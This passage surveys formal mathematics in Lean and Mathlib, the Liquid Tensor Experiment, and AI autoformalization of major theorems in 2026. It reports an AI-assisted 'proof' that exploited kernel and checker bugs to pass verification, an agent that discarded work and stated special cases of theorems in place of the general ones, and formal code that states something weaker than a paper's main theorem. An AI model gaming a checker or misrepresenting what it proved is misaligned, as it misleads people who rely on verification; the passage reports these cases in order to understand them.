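The statement about natural transformations holds by definition, since Mathlib defines the morphisms of a functor category as natural transformations. Size is subtler, because Lean arranges its types in levels called universes, and each universe has its own category of groups. General theorems about categories apply to every one of these, but no single category contains the groups of all universes, a restriction that mathematicians rarely notice.

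The set theory statement is harder. Mathlib has a theory of infinite cardinals, so the conclusion 2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₂ takes one line. The proper forcing axiom states that for every "proper" partial order and every collection of ℵ₁ dense subsets of it, one filter meets all of them. Mathlib appears to have no definition of "proper", so a user would have to supply a fairly technical one. Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn used Lean to prove that the continuum hypothesis is independent of the usual axioms of set theory, so Lean's type theory is no obstacle to this kind of work.

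Mathlib grew even though most of its proofs are in the procedural style that Wiedijk disliked. This fits Gonthier's view of that style, but nobody has built a comparable library in the declarative style with as many mathematicians, so the two styles have not had a fair comparison.

Lean's rivals still have large libraries. In June 2025, Huch's *Size of lean/mathlib* listed eight systems with libraries of more than a million lines: ACL2, HOL4, Isabelle, Lean, Metamath, Mizar, PVS and Rocq. Baanen and colleagues put Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs at 4.8 million lines and Mizar's library at 3.7 million, both larger than Mathlib, although about half of the Isabelle archive concerns algorithms. Lean has attracted most of the newcomers. Taylor calls it the most popular system among mathematicians, and Xie and colleagues call it the de facto standard for work with language models.

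Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems also shows that several systems still compete. In 2025 Isabelle and HOL Light each had formal proofs of about 90 of them, and Lean had a little over 80. Together the systems covered every theorem except Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2026 the company Anthropic completed the list with an AI-written proof of that theorem in Lean.

### The large projects

Before 2026, teams of people had already formalized several proofs that were far too long or too difficult for the systems of 1994.

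| Project | System | People | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four color theorem | Coq | Georges Gonthier | 2000 to 2004 | Complete, in 60,000 lines |
| Kepler conjecture | HOL Light, with Isabelle | 22 authors, led by Thomas Hales | 11 years from 2003 | Complete, in over 500,000 lines |
| Odd order theorem | Coq | 15, led by Gonthier | 6 years from 2006 | Complete, covering two books of group theory |
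| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Lean | More than 10, led by Johan Commelin | December 2020 to July 2022 | Complete |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean | Open collaboration, led by Buzzard | Since 2024 | Unfinished in August 2026 |

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 using large computer calculations. The referees gave up trying to check these calculations, and the journal published the paper without their complete certification. Hales then organized the formalization to settle whether the proof was correct. It corrected hundreds of small errors and, according to Avigad, a major one.

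Nobody had similar doubts about the odd order theorem, which states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable (roughly, one can build it from commutative groups). John Thompson won a Fields Medal in 1970 partly for proving it. Buzzard thinks the formalization mattered mainly because it showed that a proof assistant could handle whole books without running out of memory.

In each of these projects, much of the labor went into background material. Gonthier's team spent a large part of its six years formalizing algebra that graduate students take for granted, which gave Coq a solid algebra library. Later teams had more background material already formalized when they began. In 2023 a group around Terence Tao formalized the proof of Marton's conjecture in additive combinatorics in three weeks, before the authors had submitted their paper. That proof was much shorter,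 so better libraries don't account for all of the difference in speed.

The earlier projects also dealt with fairly simple objects such as maps, spheres and finite groups. Buzzard, Commelin and Patrick Massot wanted to know whether Lean could handle the elaborate objects of modern number theory. Over eight months, they wrote about 16,000 lines to define perfectoid spaces, which the German mathematician Peter Scholze had invented. The only example they constructed was the empty one. Buzzard admits that the project was partly a publicity stunt, and it did draw mathematicians' attention to proof assistants.

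### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

At the end of 2020, Scholze asked Buzzard whether his study group at Imperial had read the proof of a theorem in Scholze's lecture notes. The group had studied the notes but skipped that proof. Others had told Scholze the same, and he began to suspect that only he and his coauthor, Dustin Clausen, had ever read it carefully. He thought this might still be true even after refereeing, which worried him because their whole theory rested on the theorem.

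The theory, called condensed mathematics, replaces topological spaces, the usual setting for continuity, with objects that work better with algebra. For example, the real numbers can be given their usual notion of closeness, or one in which no two different numbers count as close. The map from the second version to the first that sends every number to itself is continuous and matches the numbers one to one, but its inverse is not continuous. Algebra has no good way to measure this failure. Condensed groups provide one, and Clausen and Scholze hoped to use them to bring powerful algebraic methods into analysis. The theorem shows that this approach works for the real numbers in the way they needed.

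Scholze published a challenge to formalize it, and only the Lean community responded. Massot and Commelin wrote a "blueprint", an ordinary mathematical account of the proof broken into small steps, each linked to its formal statement. A graph on the project's website showed how the steps depended on one another and used colors to mark which were finished and which were ready to start. Contributors could therefore prove one lemma without understanding the whole argument, and others could rely on it as soon as Lean accepted it.

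Within six months the team had formalized the proof's central technical result. In June 2021 Scholze announced that Lean had verified the entire part he was unsure about, and called it "absolutely insane" that proof assistants could already do this in a reasonable time. The team completed the full theorem on 14 July 2022.

The formalization also changed the proof. Scholze's argument used an object called a Breen–Deligne resolution. Mathematicians knew from results in stable homotopy theory that it existed, but had no explicit description of it. Formalizing those results would have been a large project in itself, so the team wrote down only the properties of the object that the proof used. Commelin then noticed that a much simpler, explicit object has those properties too. This removed stable homotopy theory from the proof, and Scholze expected Commelin's object to become a standard tool.

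Scholze also learned why his own proof worked. The proof moves from the real numbers to a more complicated ring of series, and when he issued the challenge he did not understand why this was necessary. When he saw that formalizing one well-known lemma required a good deal of convex geometry, he realized that the argument turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers.

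Avigad raises the possibility that computers had little to do with these insights, since anyone who spends long enough on a proof will understand it better. That may well be true of Scholze's realization, which came from following the work rather than writing Lean. Commelin's discovery is more closely connected to formalization, because having to state exactly which properties the proof used led him to it.

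### How far the kernel can be trusted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. The proof was worthless because it exploited a bug, but Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker.

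de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what failed. Lean users can define a type by listing the ways to build its elements. A tree, for example, can be a node together with a list of smaller trees. Such a definition is "nested", because trees appear inside another type, the type of lists. The kernel handles it by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the inner type had a parameter that its elements never used, the parameter vanished during this step, and the kernel did not check it. An invalid expression in that position could lead to a proof of `False`, from which every statement follows.

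Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. Ordinary proofs could not trigger the bug, since Lean's normal front end rejects the invalid expression. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the place that the kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, which its author had fixed a week before the Lean report. Kumar's proof used an invalid expression that the old version happened to accept. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

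The kernel and nanoda had different bugs, as the QED Manifesto predicted for independently written checkers, but Kumar's file exploited both at once. Independent checkers protect well against accidents, but less well against a person or an AI system that looks for a bug in each.

Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, is harsher in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that had passed a proof assistant's kernel, and he thinks the real mistake is to put so much into the kernel. Isabelle and HOL Light start from a very small logic and derive things like recursive types from it, so an error in the derivation cannot make the system inconsistent. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares mainly about soundness.

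His argument about small kernels is strong, and HOL Light is closer to the manifesto than Lean on this point. His argument against independent checkers is weaker. After the Collatz affair, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the Lean kernel with an AI system specialized in security and found several more bugs. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used these bugs in a published proof, so Paulson's statement about the historical record may still be correct. But the second checker would have been useful.

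In October 2026 the developers began shipping four additional kernels with Lean. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. If set theory is consistent, a correctly compiled con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the program and the proof, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so the check is slightly circular, and the compiler could still contain errors. The developers therefore also supply a version in another programming language, Rust, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm.

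Kernel bugs are a small worry for Mathlib itself. Its maintainers read every contribution and would probably notice a program that attacked the kernel. The Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"* also runs many checkers over the complete library, which is 112 million lines long in the format they read. Several accept all of it, the fastest in about a minute.

### What Mathlib still lacked in 2026

In *The Shape of Math To Come* (September 2025), the number theorist Alex Kontorovich wrote that he could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, because its libraries did not yet have the definitions. He also thought that new mathematics was growing faster than the formal libraries. If so, the libraries would never catch up without automation.

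According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Mathlib lacked the cycle class map, for example, which connects the geometric shapes in the conjecture with the algebra used to describe them. It also lacked most of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification of finite simple groups, so nobody could state the classification theorem using Mathlib alone.

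Rothgang calls Mathlib's scope controversial and asks whether it should cover all of mathematics or just current research. In practice, what it covers depends on whether someone with the right expertise has time to review the work. He argues that Mathlib can grow only if its group of reviewers also grows. The community has planned a training camp for new reviewers near Bonn in January 2027.

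## Formalization by AI in 2026 and the dispute over its value

Between August and November 2026, AI systems formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, the classification of finite simple groups and a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Researchers call this process autoformalization. An AI system translates informal mathematics into a formal language, and a proof assistant checks the result. Autoformalization removes much of the labor that held QED back, but mathematicians disagree about how much the resulting code is worth.

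### How agents formalize a text

Agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, do most of this work. An agent starts from a source text, such as a textbook chapter or a research paper, and breaks the argument into lemmas, noting which ones depend on which. It then states each lemma formally, with a placeholder for the proof. The placeholder, `sorry` in Lean, lets an agent use a lemma before anyone has proved it.

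Next the agent attempts a proof and runs the proof assistant on it. If the proof fails, the error message shows where it went wrong and often what remains to be proved. For example, if an agent left out the `use` line in the earlier proof about even numbers, Lean would report an unfinished proof and display the unproved goal, and the agent could add the line and try again. An agent that stays stuck may split the lemma into smaller ones, or find that the lemma is false as stated. Once no placeholders are left, the proof assistant checks all the files together.

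Lean's error messages matter a great deal. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 230 theorems. The model proved 6 when it had to give a single answer without running Lean or revising, and 163 when it could search the library, run Lean and correct itself.

The setup for autoformalization can be simple. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Josef Urban (2026), who has worked on autoformalization since 2014, describes connecting ChatGPT to Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant based on set theory, and asking it to formalize a 241-page topology textbook. A file of instructions told the agent which parts of the library it could edit and which theorems to put first. Whenever the screen had not changed for a minute, a script told the agent to reread the instructions and continue. Urban thinks the script did this one or two thousand times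 between 22 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. In those two weeks the agent wrote about 130,000 lines, using about $100 of a monthly subscription. A tool estimated that the underlying model calls cost much more.

The agent also wasted a lot of work. It once lost 9,000 lines by reverting to an old version, so Urban added a rule against that. It sometimes stated a special case instead of the general theorem. Its worst detour came in proving the Tietze extension theorem, which extends a continuous function from part of a space to the whole space. The textbook's proof sums an infinite series of functions, using facts that the book had not yet covered. The agent wrote out the first 12 terms individually, producing about 6,000 lines that the final proof did not need. It then formalized the missing facts and finished the proof, which is 10,369 lines long.

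In 2014 Urban predicted autoformalization within 25 years, by 2039, an estimate he called conservative. After this experiment, he expected autoformalization to become easy and widespread in 2026, whichever proof assistant people used.

### Three large runs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that rest on a great deal of earlier number theory. Buzzard's project to formalize a more modern proof was still under way on 7 August 2026, when Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to work on the theorem. The agents finished on 17 August.

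Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Like the blueprint of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Dozens of agents worked at once and used the graph to choose what to prove next. Each statement also had a plain-language description, so agents could search for existing results instead of proving them again.

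Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the work. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. On the fifth morning, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for a theorem of Barry Mazur that the proof needs, but they proved the last part of that theorem the same evening.

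The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. About 2.5 million of those lines are generated boilerplate. The independent checker nanoda accepted the proof, and another program confirmed that its final statement matches Mathlib's.

The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. These groups are the building blocks of finite groups, somewhat as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The theorem lists all of them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen families of groups of Lie type, and the 26 sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles and roughly 15,000 pages.

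Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. They first gave the agents a blueprint of the proof, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have put online in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The agents wrote about 43.1 million lines.

The formalization also revealed mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where the formalization had to depart from the literature. The most substantial problem was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification relies on. That argument needed repair, but the classification survived because the formal proof takes a different route.

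Axiom's next release was a formalization of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on the foundations of modern algebraic geometry. Johan de Jong started it in 2005, and hundreds of mathematicians have contributed. Every theorem has a proof and a permanent four-character tag, and every step cites the tags it depends on, so much of the planning for a formalization was already done. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, agents turned the project's roughly 7,500 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, with each declaration linked to a tag.

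For the two Axiom projects, the amount of code per source page comes to:

43,100,000 lines ÷ 15,000 pages ≈ 2,900 lines per page

16,000,000 lines ÷ 7,500 pages ≈ 2,100 lines per page

These lines-per-page figures differ from de Bruijn factors, which compare the sizes of two texts in the same unit. The line counts also include background mathematics that is not on the pages, which can badly distort the ratio. For Fermat's Last Theorem, dividing 13 million lines by Wiles's 129 pages gives about 100,000 lines per page, because most of the code formalizes results that Wiles could cite.

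Lines in Urban's file average about 46 characters, and Wiedijk assumed 3 kilobytes of text per page. If both figures held for Axiom's projects, a very rough conversion would give factors of about 44 and 33, compared with Wiedijk's 4. Some of that difference comes from background material, but agents also write very long code.

An AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about the prime numbers) came out in November and made it clearer how much AI-written formal text is unnecessary. Dehaye (2026) tracked the proof's length in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*. It had 17.5 million lines on 20 November, and volunteers trimmed it by about a fifth. On 25 November Anthropic released a readable edition, produced with Claude, that had only 478,000 lines. Contributors then merged more than 2,000 further changes in two days, but the length hardly changed. A line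 count taken just after an AI run is therefore a poor measure of how much formal text the mathematics requires.

### What agents still fail to prove

The AutoformBench test has 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. Experts wrote and reviewed the formal statements, choosing theorems that Mathlib did not directly cover. Each model received the statement and the textbook's proof, and could spend up to $200 per task. It had to write the Lean proof and any missing definitions and lemmas. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, solved 281 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 211. Another model solved one that Astra missed, and no model solved the other 59.

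Arnal and colleagues found that the branch of mathematics made little difference to the models' success rate. The models did worse on tasks that required a lot of supporting material, solving on average 66.4% of the tasks with one proof to fill in but only 32.5% of those with several. In Astra's successful solutions, 94% of the proof code was in supporting definitions and lemmas. In a separate comparison, the textbook helped Opus 5 only slightly, presumably because the model had already learned the mathematics. It solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it.

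A limit of $200 is tiny compared with the Fermat run, which used about six billion tokens of model output, so some of the 59 tasks might be solved with a larger budget. In one way the test is easier than real formalization, because people supplied the statements. It also gives full marks to any correct proof, even if later projects couldn't use the code.

### Whether the statement is the right one

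The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. Statement fidelity is a separate matter: the formal statement must also mean the same as the informal theorem, and the QED Manifesto had already warned that no machine could guarantee this. Buzzard gives a simple example on his blog, Xena, which amounts to the following:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
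```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers `ℕ` include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement should have required *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive.

People would soon notice this error, because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a theorem too easy, like the mistyped definition of "even" discussed earlier, is more dangerous.

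A person who knows Lean can spot mistakes like these in two lines of code. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check because its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. In November 2026 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's agents proved it.

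A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is evidence that its list omits no group. If the code constructed the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. But a successful proof does not protect against a definition that is too broad. If one of the families accidentally included every group, the classification would be trivially true, so someone still has to read the definitions.

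Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with code and says that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

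Some mathematicians now concentrate on formalizing statements. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) lists two such projects: Formal Conjectures, which collects formal statements of open problems, and the Annals Challenge, which aims to state the theorems published in the *Annals of Mathematics* without proving them. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor recommend that authors learn to read Lean even if they never write it. Their group practised with a game in which a language model produced two formal versions of a theorem, one correct and one with a subtle error, and players had to find the error.

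### The dispute over value

In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. released AI-written code for theorems by Maryna Viazovska about packing spheres in higher dimensions. A team of mathematicians was already formalizing her work. The team tried to clean up the company's code for the 8-dimensional theorem but found this more trouble than it was worth, so they threw the code away and started again, still with plenty of help from AI.

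Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) use this case in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* to argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. All seven are prominent in the Lean community and would like nearly all of mathematics to be formalized. But they point out that nobody seriously doubted the sphere-packing theorems or Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof has to offer something besides certainty. It should help mathematicians generalize results, connect different fields and find better definitions. They expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value. They consider a "lousy formalization" of existing results worse than none, and they fear that a rushed attempt to formalize everything could waste millions of dollars and discourage better work.

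The companies emphasize speed and checking. Anthropic argues that AI now produces proofs faster than people can referee them, and that formalization may be the only practical way to keep up. It also reports that three personal Claude subscriptions were enough to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days, so such work may not be limited to large laboratories. Axiom can point to the errors it found in the classification, and offers the Stacks Project formalization as a library that anyone can import.

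How much certainty a formal proof adds depends on the theorem. Avigad and colleagues are right that formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem removed no real doubt. For new results a formal proof can remove a great deal, as they accept for OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. They found the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that the result was correct. Mathematicians who formally check their own papers benefit in the same way. Liehr and colleagues distinguish such "one-off" verification from building a library, and the quality of the code hardly matters for a one-off check. The classification falls between these cases, since mathematicians believed the theorem but part of its published proof needed repair.

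The claim that AI-written formalizations can be reused is harder to defend. When Anthropic published the Fermat proof, it quoted Buzzard as saying that they were "now robust enough to be built upon". Six weeks later, he and his colleagues predicted that this one would have little ongoing value. The two judgments are compatible, because the agents built thousands of theorems on top of one another but proved the deep ones only in the special cases they needed. Anthropic acknowledges that Mathlib would not yet accept the code. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, reports that the code takes roughly five and a half hours to compile, even with 96 processor cores and more than 150 gigabytes of memory.

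Asher nevertheless wants to formalize all known mathematics as soon as possible, and supports a proposal by Jared Duker Lichtman for a coordinated public project. Lichtman estimates that the project would take on the order of 10 billion lines, about 4,000 times the size of Mathlib. Asher's best argument is that each group now formalizes background material again for its own project, in code that is incompatible with everyone else's. This material can be much longer than the proof that uses it. An AI disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture took about 33,000 lines of Lean when the code assumed two results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, and 1.2 million lines without those assumptions.

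This brings Asher closer to Avigad and colleagues than his title suggests. Both want one coherent library with each concept defined once. They differ over how fast to build it, and much depends on whether AI systems can choose good definitions. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, judge them weaker at this than at writing proofs. The shortened Riemann proof is a reason for optimism because it shows that AI can replace bloated code within days. The sphere-packing team threw away the Math, Inc. code and carried on, so that case is evidence of wasted work rather than lasting damage. But a shorter proof of one theorem is not a library, and Axiom's Stacks Project will be a better test once other people try to build on it.

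Tau Ceti, a library built on top of Mathlib, is an attempt to get both speed and coherence. AI systems write all the code and review one another's work, while people decide what to formalize and write the criteria for review. AI review avoids Mathlib's long queue for human reviewers, but it also means that a definition can enter the library before any expert has read it. Tau Ceti contains the definitions that Axiom's classification theorem relies on, including those of the sporadic groups that Buzzard was concerned about. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative are helping to start the project.

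Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed the same problem at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that subject experts guide how reusable formal libraries are built and maintained. It also recommends that departments count formalization and the upkeep of shared projects in hiring and promotion, which would give those experts a reason to do this work.
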